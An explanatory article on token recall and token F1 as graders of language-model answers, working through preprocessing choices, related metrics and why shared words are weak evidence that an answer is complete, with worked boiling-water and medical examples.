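# Token-overlap recall as a grader of language-model answers: what shared words show about completeness

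## How token recall is computed

Token recall is a score for free-text answers. It is the share of the words in a reference answer, usually written by a person, that also appear in the answer being graded. If eight words in the reference count toward the score and a model's answer contains six of them, the score is 0.75. A token here is a word after the grader has put it in lower case and removed punctuation. Language models also split text into "tokens", many of which are fragments of words, but token recall doesn't use those.

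Token recall exists because reading answers is slow. A multiple-choice test is easy to mark, but a language model answers an open question in sentences, and someone has to decide whether they cover what they should. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), a study of how to grade chat-style models, tested four models on 13,529 questions from three sets. People read 1,200 of the roughly 54,000 answers. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, had 171,228 answers to mark in an experiment on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents found by a search step. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), a paper on Amazon's open-source evaluation toolkit, points out that this tedious work must be repeated as new models come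 out and developers fine-tune old ones. A program that counts shared words can mark all these answers quickly and cheaply, and it gives the same score each time. Question-answering researchers were grading this way as early as 2000.

### From two texts to one number

The grader starts with two strings, the reference and the model's answer.

1. Put both into lower case, delete the punctuation and collapse runs of spaces.
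2. Split each text into words at the spaces.
3. Optionally, drop stop words: "the", "at", "is" and other function words that turn up in nearly any English sentence.
4. Optionally, stem what remains, which means cutting off endings so that "raining" becomes "rain".
5. Reduce each list to a set, in which every word counts once, and find the words that the two sets share.
6. Divide the number of shared words by the number of words in the reference's set.
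7. If the question has several acceptable references, do this for each and keep the best score.

Much of this procedure comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of more than 100,000 reading-comprehension questions. Its scoring ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and used the highest score across all the reference answers.

Write *G* for the reference's set of words and *M* for the set from the model's answer. Then

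$$\text{recall}=\frac{|G\cap M|}{|G|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|G\cap M|}{|M|}$$

where the top line counts the shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that come from the reference. Token F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of its two inputs:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,|G\cap M|}{|G|+|M|}$$

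The right-hand form is equivalent to the definition in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) and is easier to compute by hand. Extra words in the answer increase |*M*| and so lower F1, but the formula for recall doesn't include |*M*|.

### Boiling water

For example, the reference "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude because air pressure is lower" has 14 words. Removing the five stop words ("at" twice, "a", "because", "is") leaves nine, and "lower" appears twice, so *G* has eight members: water, boils, lower, temperature, high, altitude, air, pressure. The sentence states two facts, that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude and that lower air pressure is the cause.

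Answer A is "Up a mountain there is less atmosphere pressing down, so water comes to the boil while cooler". It is correct and includes both facts. Removing the stop words (up, a, there, is, down, so, to, the, while) leaves mountain, less, atmosphere, pressing, water, comes, boil and cooler. Only "water" is in *G*. Recall and precision are both 1/8, so F1 is also 1/8, or about 0.13. Stemming reduces "boils" to "boil", which adds a second match and raises all three scores to 2/8. It does not match "pressing" with "pressure", because the Porter stemmer, a common tool for English, reduces them to "press" and "pressur".

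Answer B copies the reference but changes the first "lower" to "higher", which makes the sentence false. Recall is still 8/8 because the answer contains every member of *G*, including "lower", which also appears in the clause about pressure. Adding "higher" brings *M* to nine words, so precision is 8/9 and F1 is 16/17, or 0.94.

Answer C, "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude", stops before "because". It has six of the eight words, for a recall of 6/8, a precision of 6/6 and an F1 of 12/14, or 0.86. C leaves out one of the two facts but loses only a quarter of the recall, because the missing clause repeats "lower" and its only new content words are "air" and "pressure".

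### Sets and counts

B's full marks depend on *G* listing "lower" once. Many graders count repeats instead. They look up how often each word *w* occurs in the reference, *c*<sub>G</sub>(*w*), and in the answer, *c*<sub>M</sub>(*w*), and credit the smaller number:

$$\text{recall, repeats counted}=\frac{\sum_w \min\big(c_G(w),\,c_M(w)\big)}{\sum_w c_G(w)}$$

The reference now has nine words to find. B scores 8/9 because it has one "lower" where the reference has two, while A scores 1/9 and C scores 6/9. B misses a word only because the reference repeats "lower", so its score doesn't show that the counting version detects its error. If the reference had ended "because air pressure falls", no content word would repeat, and both versions would give B 8/9.

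Counting repeated words seems to be more common than ignoring repeats. *SpectRAG* (2026), a paper on choosing documents for RAG, defines overlap this way, as does the code of two research toolkits, PyTerrier and FlexRAG, and of Microsoft's .NET evaluation library (in *Common\F1Algorithm.cs*). The Python package micm-nlp uses sets, so repeating a correct word does not raise an answer's score.

The definitions in *Accuracy*, a documentation page for Amazon's cloud service AWS, don't specify whether repeated words count, but the scored examples in AWS's *Model evaluation results* show that they don't. In one example, the question is when the film *Inception* came out, and the reference answer is "July 16, 2010". The model gives the date twice, then keeps repeating the same few questions about the film. AWS reports a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.11 and an F1 of 0.19. Without its articles,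 the answer has about 124 words, only 28 of them distinct, so counting distinct words gives the reported precision of 3/28, or 0.11. Counting repeats would lower precision to 3/124, or 0.02, but leave recall at 1.0.

### What the clean-up decides

Papers tend to give the clean-up a sentence or two, as if it were housekeeping. It moves the score a good deal. Here are the three boiling-water answers under different settings:

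| Setting | Recall A | Recall B | Recall C | F1 A | F1 B | F1 C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words dropped, each word once | 1/8 | 8/8 | 6/8 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Same, with stemming | 2/8 | 8/8 | 6/8 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Same as first row, capitals kept | 0/8 | 8/8 | 6/8 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Stop words dropped, repeats counted | 1/9 | 8/9 | 6/9 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Only articles dropped, each word once | 2/11 | 11/11 | 7/11 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
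| Only articles dropped, repeats counted | 2/13 | 12/13 | 8/13 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Nothing dropped, each word once | 3/12 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Nothing dropped, repeats counted, stemming | 4/14 | 13/14 | 9/14 | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Answer A's recall ranges from 0 to 0.29 depending on the setting, even though the answer stays the same. The zero occurs because the reference opens with "Water" and A has "water". The 3/12 is higher than 1/8, but two of the three matches are "a" and "is", which shouldn't earn credit. Similarly, in another of AWS's scored examples, a list of influential people in technology, the recall of 0.47 comes from matching 7 of 15 words, one of which is "in". Under every setting, the false answer ranks first and the complete, correct answer ranks last.

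There is no agreed list of stop words. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) drops the three articles and the word "answer". The longer list used for the first row also removes "because", the only word in the reference that marks the second fact as an explanation of the first. Even articles matter when answers are short. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an F1 of 0.40 for "The country is Sweden" against the reference "Sweden", which counts "the" as a word. The SQuAD rule drops "the", so the F1 would be 0.50.

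Stemming can also inflate a false answer's score. The Porter stemmer does not change "higher" or "lower", but a more thorough tool that reduced them to "high" and "low" would make B's set of words identical to the reference's and raise the false answer's F1 from 0.94 to 1.

Punctuation can change the score. If the reference and Answer C both end in a full stop and the grader leaves it in, "altitude." in C no longer matches "altitude", the reference gains an extra token "lower.", and C drops from 6/8 to 5/9. The treatment of hyphens matters too. PyTerrier deletes them along with other punctuation, so "high-altitude" becomes the single word "highaltitude", and "Water boils at a lower temperature in high-altitude places" scores 4/8. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* replaces each hyphen with a space, and under that rule the same answer scores 6/8.

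Some graders apply rules before comparing any words. *BOS Summary* (2026) scores only the text after the marker "Answer:" when a model writes out its reasoning first. For yes-or-no questions, PyTerrier sets F1 to 0 if the reference is "yes" and the answer is anything but a bare "yes". So "Yes, he is a member of the band" gets an F1 of 0, although its token recall is 1/1.

The steps above assume English text. Dropping "a", "an" and "the" leaves Spanish and Arabic articles in place, and Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of facts that models know but fail to produce, used a clean-up that handles those articles and splits Chinese and Japanese into single characters. According to the paper, F1 in those two languages is therefore not comparable with F1 in the others.

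Finally, when a question has several references, the rule is to keep the best score. If the boiling-water question had a second, shorter reference, "a lower temperature", answer C would contain both of that reference's content words, and its recall would rise to 2/2 even though the second fact is still missing. FlexRAG picks the best reference separately for each score. C would then get its recall of 1.0 from the short reference and its precision of 1.0 and F1 of 0.80 from the long one, a combination that no single comparison could produce.

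### Exact match, containment and ROUGE

Several other scores look much like token recall and sometimes share its name.

Exact match is 1 if the cleaned-up answer and reference are identical and 0 otherwise. Answers A, B and C all get 0. People's answers often fail it too. When the SQuAD team scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%, mostly because one person had included an inessential phrase and another had not. One such pair was "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the long answer is the reference, token recall is 0.5, because the short answer has two of its four words (without "the"). If the short answer is the reference, token recall is 1. Definitions of exact match also vary. AWS has a "quasi" version that removes articles, punctuation, capitals and extra spaces, but its example counts "in Antarctica" as a match for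 "Antarctica", although "in" is not an article.

Containment is 1 if the whole reference appears in the answer as an unbroken string, and it suits short references. For example, a model is asked where the band One Direction are from and replies "One Direction are from London, England", and the reference is "London, England". *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* reports an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 0.5 for this answer. Containment and token recall are both 1. The two scores differ when the reference is a full sentence, and containment again gives A, B and C a 0. The same paper calls containment "Recall (Strict)", and FlexRAG calls it "accuracy". *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026), a paper on compressing a model's working memory, applies containment to each item in a list of target strings and reports the share that appear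 in the response as "set recall". A figure with "recall" in its name may therefore be token recall, containment, or the share of target strings found.

ROUGE is a family of word-overlap scores for summaries. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and its recall is very nearly token recall with repeats counted. In practice, they differ in their defaults. ROUGE keeps stop words, and toolkits often turn on stemming (the last row of the table above). PyTerrier also computes ROUGE against the first reference only, while its F1 is the best score across all references.

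ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The sample data in Microsoft's *Textual similarity evaluators* includes the pair "Paris is the largest city in France" and "The largest city in France is Paris". Token recall and ROUGE-1 recall, which ignore word order, are both 1 for this pair. ROUGE-L recall is only 5/7, because the longest shared sequence is "the largest city in France", even though the two sentences mean the same thing.

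### Where these scores are in use

Evaluation toolkits report token recall by itself less often than F1. PyTerrier computes recall as a step towards F1 but returns only F1. FlexRAG and AWS report recall separately, and AWS suggests it for verbose models because it does not penalise length. Nearly every evaluation toolkit includes word-overlap F1, among them the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect (UK AISI, *Standard Scorers*), Hugging Face's Lighteval (*Lighteval documentation*) and Stanford's HELM (CRFM, *Metrics*). Microsoft's version also marks each answer as a pass or fail, with a default pass mark of 0.5. Answers B and C pass under every setting in the table, and Answer A fails under every one. When paraphrases should count as equivalent, Microsoft directs users to an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answer with the reference in view.

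Research papers from 2025 and 2026 still use token F1 as the main grade where reference answers are short. *BOS Summary* does so for questions about a passage, and *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* for questions about one or several documents. Elsewhere, papers mostly report F1 alongside an LLM judge's grades. Ross and colleagues computed token recall, F1 and exact match in addition to using a judge. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used F1 and a judge to compare the difficulty of *MemRR*, a benchmark of memory over long conversations with images, with that of two older benchmarks. *On the Tip of the Tongue* uses overlap scores to check the judge, and reports that giving a model the first token of the answer raised F1 by 13.0 to 33.7 points, depending on the model. Researchers also use recall outside grading. In *Learning What Not to Forget*, Lia and Mazumder (2026) trained a small program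 to decide which parts of a conversation an assistant should keep. They labelled a turn as worth keeping if it contained at least 40% of the content words of a later answer.

Scores that take little compute can also be used to select which answers a grading model checks. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* documents a "cascade" that runs the scorer needing the least compute first and passes an answer to a grading model only if no earlier scorer has marked it correct. According to the documentation, the earlier scorers must not produce false positives. If token recall ran first, Answer B would score 8/8 and be marked correct, so the grading model would never check it.

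## What a complete answer is, and the argument from shared words to completeness

Token recall measures shared words, but people mostly use it to judge whether an answer is complete. In research on grading, "complete" can mean two things, and neither is the same as "correct".

An answer is correct if what it states is true. It covers the reference if it states every fact in the reference, in any words. It covers the question if it states everything the question calls for. Answer C from the boiling-water example, "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude", is correct and covers one of the reference's two facts. Whether it covers the question depends on what the question is. C is enough if someone asked how altitude affects the boiling point, but not if they asked why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, because it only repeats what they already said.

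Experts who read answers closely judge correctness and completeness separately. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which deals with scholarly questions, has separate codes for "incomplete" and "incorrect", and an answer can get both. All ten experts in the second phase of that study mentioned some kind of incompleteness unprompted. In another case, an expert asked for the most influential sources, meaning the works an author had relied on most, and the model discussed unspecified sources from other disciplines. Its answer covered none of the question, even if everything in it was true.

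Definitions of completeness vary more. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering in businesses, measures completeness against the reference. A language model lists the reference's information points and calculates the share that the answer contains. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical evaluation, measures completeness against the question. Its top grade requires all the essential medical information, but an answer can leave out reference details that the question doesn't need. *GroUSE* (2024), a benchmark for testing graders, requires an answer to include everything in the supplied passages that is relevant to the question. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), on medical chatbots, considers only whether an answer omits information critical for patient safety. The same answer could easily pass some of these tests and fail others. From here on, "complete" means that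 an answer covers the question.

### Fact recall

Fact recall is the share of the reference's facts that the answer states. If *F* is the set of facts in the reference, then

$$\text{fact recall}=\frac{|\{f\in F:\ \text{the answer states } f\}|}{|F|}$$

This is the formula for token recall with facts in place of words. On the boiling-water answers, the two scores produce opposite rankings:

| Answer | Token recall | Fact recall |
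|---|---|---|
| A, correct, in other words | 1/8 | 2/2 |
| B, "lower" changed to "higher" | 8/8 | 0/2 |
| C, stops before "because" | 6/8 | 1/2 |

B gets 0 because it presents low pressure as the cause of a *higher* boiling point. A grader who listed "air pressure is lower at high altitude" as a third fact would give both B and C 1/3. The score therefore depends on how the grader splits the reference into facts, which is a matter of judgement.

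Fact recall is older than today's language models. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" An assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that a person could mark as present in or absent from a response, and starred the vital ones, which a good definition had to include. For Reeve there were three vital nuggets (actor, accident, treatment) and three optional ones. One system's response mentioned that he was an actor, that he had an accident and that he became a spokesman for his cause, which covered three of the six nuggets but only two of the three vital ones. Recall counted only vital nuggets, so the response scored 2/3.

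To judge completeness directly, someone has to list the required facts and decide whether the answer states each one. Token recall counts shared words instead, so using it to judge completeness requires an argument that shared words are evidence of completeness.

### Four premises

The argument from shared words to completeness needs four premises:

1. The reference states what a complete answer needs, and no more.
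2. Each needed fact has its fair share of the reference's words.
3. An answer that states a fact uses the reference's words for it.
4. An answer that uses those words states the fact.

To conclude that an answer scoring 0.9 is complete, we have to assume that the reference contains everything needed to answer the question (premise 1), that the tenth of its words missing from the answer added nothing essential (premise 2), and that the shared words express the same facts in both texts (premise 4). Premise 3 doesn't matter here, because if good answers often use other words, some complete answers will score low, but that is no reason to doubt one that scored high.

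If an answer scores 0.2, calling it incomplete assumes that missing words mean missing facts (premise 3), that so many missing words must include something important (premise 2), and that the question needed what is missing (premise 1). Premise 4 is not needed, because the conclusion doesn't rely on the few words that matched.

Answer A is a counterexample to premise 3, and Answer B is a counterexample to premise 4. The next section covers both problems. Premises 1 and 2 are only about the reference, so we can test them without grading any answers.

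### When the reference is one good answer among several

For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions people had typed into Google that treats each as having a single answer. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several. For example, the first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. If the reference is "16 November 2001", the premiere date has a token recall of 2/3, and so does any wrong date in the same month. In NQ-Open's test data, different annotators' answers to the same question matched only 49.2% of the time, largely because of such ambiguity.

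Not all of these answers conflict. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) identified 206 questions in the AmbigQA data that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous although their answers could all be true together. One is about where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its answers name a peak, a state and a country. Token recall scores compatible answers the same way as conflicting ones. "Rome" and "Italy" are both true answers to "Where is the Colosseum?", but if one is the reference and the other is the answer, the score is 0.

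Adding references helps, but it is hard to know when the list is complete. The AmbigQA workers tried to find every valid answer, but *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (2021) reports a manual check of 25 system answers that the benchmark had marked wrong, and 80% of them were acceptable. Of the 25, 52% reworded a listed answer, which is a failure of premise 3. The other 28%, or seven answers, were valid but missing from the list. The sample is small, but other benchmarks have the same problem. *CulturalCrosswords* (2026) accepts listed alternatives to its reference answers and warns that unlisted ones may also be correct. *SQUARE* (2023), which proposes grading against several right and wrong references, describes collecting references that cover everything an answer might need as challenging and very expensive.

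Gaps in the reference cause a different problem when the question asks for a list, because an incomplete answer can then get full recall. *QAMPARI* (2022), a benchmark of questions with many answers each, also has incomplete answer sets. If ten films fit a question and the reference names only eight of them, an answer with those eight has a token recall of 1.0 but omits two films.

Open questions are harder still, because no particular answer is necessary. A person can give a good reply to "How should I organize my desk?" without mentioning anything in the reference. Lee, Park and colleagues took 1,013 questions from Dolly-15K, a collection of instructions and responses, and classified 948 as open in this sense.

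Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, measured how much good answers to open questions overlap. They used ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, with about 12 human answers per question. They scored the longest human answer to each question against the others. For comparison, they scored two useless answers the same way: the question repeated five times, and a random answer to a different question.

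| Text scored, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Word-overlap F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human answer | 26.7 | 21.2 |
| Question copied five times | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| Random answer to another question | 17.8 | 16.2 |

On ROUGE-L, a real answer scores only about one point higher than a copy of the question. These are not pure recall scores, and some of the low overlap must come from people saying the same thing in different words. The forum answers may also make the problem look worse than it is, since later writers can see earlier answers and may try to add something new. Still, if one person's good answer is the reference, another person's good answer will probably score badly, and it would be a mistake to call it incomplete.

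### When the reference has too much or too little

People who write reference answers tend to add helpful information that a complete answer doesn't need. In *K-QA*, Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) had physicians answer 201 patients' questions, split the answers into 1,589 statements, and sort these into 892 that an answer must have and 697 that would be nice to have. In an answer about the itchiness of ringworm, three of the four statements were essential, and the fourth gave information about ringworm unrelated to itching.

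The essential statements average 14.9 words and the optional ones 13.7, so the optional ones account for about 42% of the words. An answer that repeated every essential statement word for word and added nothing else would be complete by the physicians' standard. But its token recall would be only about 0.58 if the grader used the full list of statements as its reference and counted repeated words. Recall would be somewhat higher if each word counted once, because the optional statements reuse some words.

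References can also be incomplete. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a paper by entrants in a contest on answering from documents, notes that the annotators' search tools could miss relevant material, especially for broad questions such as how to open a small business. It warns that systems that find more than the annotators did may lose marks. That can happen under F1, which penalises extra words. Under token recall, extra words don't lower the score, but an answer that only repeats the incomplete reference gets 1.0 and looks complete.

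A few references are useless for grading. The grading instructions in *Jarvis* (2026), a paper on a speech assistant for group conversations, have a category for references that no correct answer could have matched. This category includes bare citation markers, sentences that end before stating the fact, stray characters and answers to some other question. If the reference is a citation marker, every good answer has a token recall of 0.

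### When the full list of facts is known

A definite list of the facts a complete answer needs would remove all these defects. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to identify such a list. They instead assume that a chosen collection of texts contains all the key information, and two of their three methods filter out what is irrelevant to the question. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, explain that the right number of facts depends on the question, the level of detail requested and what the person needs to know.

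Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, found a partial exception in motor racing. Formula One publishes detailed timing data, which a program can use to list the facts that an explanation of a driver's tyre strategy should include: the number of stops, the laps on which they happened, the tyre changes and the finishing position. This let Santillana measure correctness and coverage separately. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six general-purpose models (the data supported 89% of its claims) but the lowest coverage (46% of the listed facts). In English, it covered 84%, more than any of the others. Its precision was about the same in both languages, so precision alone would not have shown the difference.

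Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, where the record for each forecast has only a few fields, such as temperature and wind. Even in these settings, the list is complete only for the types of fact that count under Santillana's rules, and an answer gets no credit for a true and useful detail of any other type. Premise 1 holds here mainly because the person who built the test defined what an explanation needs. Few of the questions people ask a chatbot have a comparable record to check the answer against.

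### One word in ten

Premise 2 can fail even when the reference is perfect. Suppose the ten-word reference is "Adults take 200mg ibuprofen every six hours with some food". An answer that omits only "200mg" still reads naturally and contains nine of the ten words, so its token recall is 0.9. An answer that omits only "some" gets the same score, although it loses nothing that matters. If the question was about the dose, the answer without "200mg" is missing everything that was asked for.

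The reference answer "Do not take ibuprofen if you have a stomach ulcer" also has ten words. An answer that omits only "not" gives the opposite advice, and its token recall is again 0.9. Many stop-word lists include "not", along with "do", "if", "you", "have" and "a". Removing these words leaves "take", "ibuprofen", "stomach" and "ulcer", and the dangerous answer contains all four, so its score rises to 1.0.

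Real systems make this kind of error. *KPQA* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model answering how many steps a hypothesis test involves. The reference answer is "Four steps are involved in a hypothesis test", but the model answered that there are seven. Human graders gave the model's answer 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its ROUGE-L score was 0.713. Its token recall would be 7/8 counting every word, or 4/5 without stop words.

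Longer references don't solve the problem, because writers don't give facts space in proportion to their importance. In *K-QA*, an essential statement is only about one word longer than an optional one. The statements for an average answer come to about 114 words, so leaving out an essential one lowers recall by roughly 0.13 and leaving out an optional one lowers it by 0.12. A score of 0.87 could mean that the answer skipped some background or a warning.

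### Weighting words by rarity

One repair is to let some words count for more than others. If each word *w* in the reference has a weight *u*(*w*), then

$$\text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum_{w\in G\cap M}u(w)}{\sum_{w\in G}u(w)}$$

The usual choice is inverse document frequency, or IDF, which gives rare words more weight. In a collection of *N* documents, of which *n*<sub>w</sub> contain the word,

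$$u(w)=\log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

A word that appears in every document gets a weight of 0, so IDF removes the need for a stop-word list. It would probably also help catch the missing dose, because "200mg" is much rarer than "take" or "food". It can't help catch the missing "not", because "not" is one of the most common words in English.

Weighting words by rarity can also raise the score of a wrong answer. Suppose that in a million documents, "four" and "involved" each appear in 100,000, "steps" and "test" each in 50,000, and "hypothesis" in 1,000. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 1, 1, 1.3, 1.3 and 3, and the weights of "are", "in" and "a" are close to 0. The "seven steps" answer misses only "four", so its weighted recall is 6.6/7.6, or 0.87, compared with 0.80 when the five content words count equally. The heaviest word is "hypothesis", which the model could copy from the question.

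Lee, Yoon and colleagues therefore weight words by their importance to the question. They trained a classifier on datasets that mark which words in a sentence answer the question, and used its output as the weights. In the hypothesis-test example, this lowers ROUGE-L from 0.713 to 0.127, much closer to the human score. The method works less well when the answer has no short key phrase. Among 100 cases where one version of their score differed widely from human judgments, 31 came from questions that asked for a description, and the weights caused the disagreement in 17 of those. This limits the method's use for judging completeness, which matters most for answers with several parts.

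### Marking facts as vital

The other repair is to weight facts. Let *v*(*f*) be the importance of a fact, and let *s*(*f*) be 1 if the answer states it and 0 if not:

$$\text{weighted fact recall}=\frac{\sum_{f\in F}v(f)\,s(f)}{\sum_{f\in F}v(f)}$$

Voorhees's vital nuggets are the case where *v* is 1 for a vital fact and 0 for any other, and Manes and colleagues use the same rule for their essential statements. Jafari and colleagues use a finer scale. They have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, then rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them.

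Marking facts as vital removes the surplus from a reference, so it repairs part of premise 1 as well as premise 2. It could even improve token recall if the grader counted only the words in vital facts. The 42% of words in *K-QA*'s optional statements would then no longer matter. But the dose would still be one word in ten unless someone listed it as a separate fact. The clinical grading instructions in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) show how finely facts have to be split. Under those instructions, "antibiotic given" counts as an omission when the source specifies one gram of ceftriaxone every 24 hours.

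Even a weighted average can hide a serious gap. A medical answer that states nine of ten equally weighted vital facts but omits "call an ambulance" scores 0.9. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, argues that completeness therefore can't be a simple proportion, and that omitting a safety-critical item should cap the score. It cites a study in which models did well on low-stakes items, such as communication, but often omitted urgent ones.

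Judgments of what is vital also differ. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used GPT-4o to decide which statements were must-have for one set of medical questions, and a medical student independently labelled 293 of the statements. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.9% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.554.

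Marking which statements are essential takes far less time than writing the reference. The *K-QA* physicians spent about 400 hours on their answers, 30 on splitting them into statements and 20 on deciding which were essential. But marking only sorts statements already in the reference, so it can't add a fact the author forgot, or the other good answers if the author picked one of several.

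## The same fact in other words, and the same words without the fact

Premises 3 and 4 of the argument from shared words to completeness depend on the answer as well as the reference. When premise 3 fails, the answer states a fact in other words and the word score doesn't credit it (a missed match). When premise 4 fails, the word score credits shared words although the answer doesn't state the fact (a false match).

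### Missed matches

Most of the examples here come from two 2023 studies. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, examined correct answers that exact match had rejected. Wang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, categorized the mistakes made by three kinds of grader. The scores are token recall, with only the articles dropped and each word counted once.

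| Kind | Reference | Answer | Token recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Physician | A medical practitioner | 0/1 |
| Synonym | a virtual reality simulator | a virtual reality world | 2/3 |
| Paraphrase | Photosynthesis | The mechanism plants use to transform light into energy | 0/1 |
| Name variant | Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar | B. R. Ambedkar | 1/3 |
| Number format | the 16th century | 1524 | 0/2 |
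| Punctuation | s-block | s block | 0/1 |
| Less specific | July 4, 1960 | 1960 | 1/3 |
| Less specific | Camping World Stadium | Orlando, Florida | 0/3 |

All of these references have three words or fewer, so a single unmatched word costs at least a third of the score.

Token recall handles some differences in date format. Wang and colleagues give the reference "8 September 2010" and an answer that puts the month first. Containment is 0 because the order differs, but token recall ignores order and is 3/3. The format "2010-09-08" scores 0/3 if the grader deletes hyphens, and 1/3 if it replaces them with spaces, because then only the year matches.

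Inflection, the change in a word's form to suit the grammar, causes misses even in English. "The doctor diagnosed it late" scores 1/2 against "late diagnosis". The Porter stemmer doesn't help, because it cuts "diagnosed" to "diagnos" and "diagnosis" to "diagnosi". In languages that inflect more heavily, even names change. In Finnish, a natural one-word answer to "Where is it?" is "Helsingissä" ("in Helsinki"), which scores 0/1 against "Helsinki".

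Chinese is written without spaces between words, which can make recall scores too low or too high. If the grader splits only at spaces, a whole sentence counts as one word, so a correct sentence that includes 北京 (Beijing) scores 0/1 against that name. If the grader splits into single characters, the wrong answer 南京 (Nanjing) scores 1/2, because both names contain 京 ("capital").

Answers that are more or less detailed than the reference are the hardest to classify. One question in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues asks when the 50th star was added to the United States flag. "1960" scores 1/3 against "July 4, 1960", but the full date scores 1/1 against "1960". The human graders accepted both. The grading prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026), a paper on when a model should revise its draft answer, tells the grader to accept other names and date formats but reject answers that are broader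 or narrower than the reference. Under that rule, "1960" is wrong when the reference is the full date, so its low score isn't a missed match. The right rule depends on how much detail the question calls for, so these cases are as much a problem for premise 1 as for premise 3.

### How much rewording costs

Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025), in *HIVMedQA*, measured how much rewording lowers a correct answer's score. Their benchmark consists of open questions about HIV care, each with an expert-checked reference answer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the references in different words with the same meaning, then scored the rewrites against the originals. The rewrites were correct by design, but their average F1 was only 0.47.

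The study calls its score token F1, but the score compares only the sets of medical terms that a program picks out of the two texts. Changes to function words therefore can't explain much of the loss.

The researchers then tried to recover some of the lost score with synonyms, counting two terms as a match if their synonym lists shared any entry. Lists from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, raised the average to 0.49. Lists from WordNet, a general database of English words, raised it to 0.50, as did a dictionary that GPT-4o wrote for the terms in the references. Combining the GPT-4o dictionary with lemmatisation, which replaces each word with its dictionary form, gave the best result, 0.53, and recovered about a ninth of the lost score.

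GPT-4o also served as an LLM judge and gave the rewritten answers average scores of 4.7 to 5 out of 5 on each of five criteria. These scores are weak evidence that the judge is good, because GPT-4o had written those answers and the researchers chose the judging prompt that scored them highest. For the journal version of the study, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) had four clinicians rate nine answers. The judge's scores agreed with the clinicians' ratings better than the word scores did, though nine answers is a small sample.

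The models' own answers averaged between 0.14 and 0.23, even with the best synonym method, but wording explains only part of these low scores. One reference is "Cryptosporidium parvum is the most likely causal organism". Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the patient's symptoms and test results and concluded that the most likely causal organism is Cryptosporidium, without giving the species. Its answer scored 0.15, although its token recall would be 6/7, or 0.86, because only "parvum" is missing. Most of the loss comes from the extra medical terms in a longer answer, which lower precision.

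Kamalloo and colleagues collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open and judged every answer by hand. They accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as a reference answer, 20.6% replied to questions with a set of possible answers, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference. Ambiguous questions and wrong references accounted for about 14%. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 12.6% on exact match and 71.4% with the human graders.

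Token recall would have missed fewer of these answers. About a tenth of the 493 contained the reference inside a longer explanation, such as a sentence saying that Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 when the reference was "1995". Token recall gives such answers full marks. Another 11.4% differed from the reference by a minor word or two, as "citizens" does from "ordinary citizens", and would get at least partial credit.

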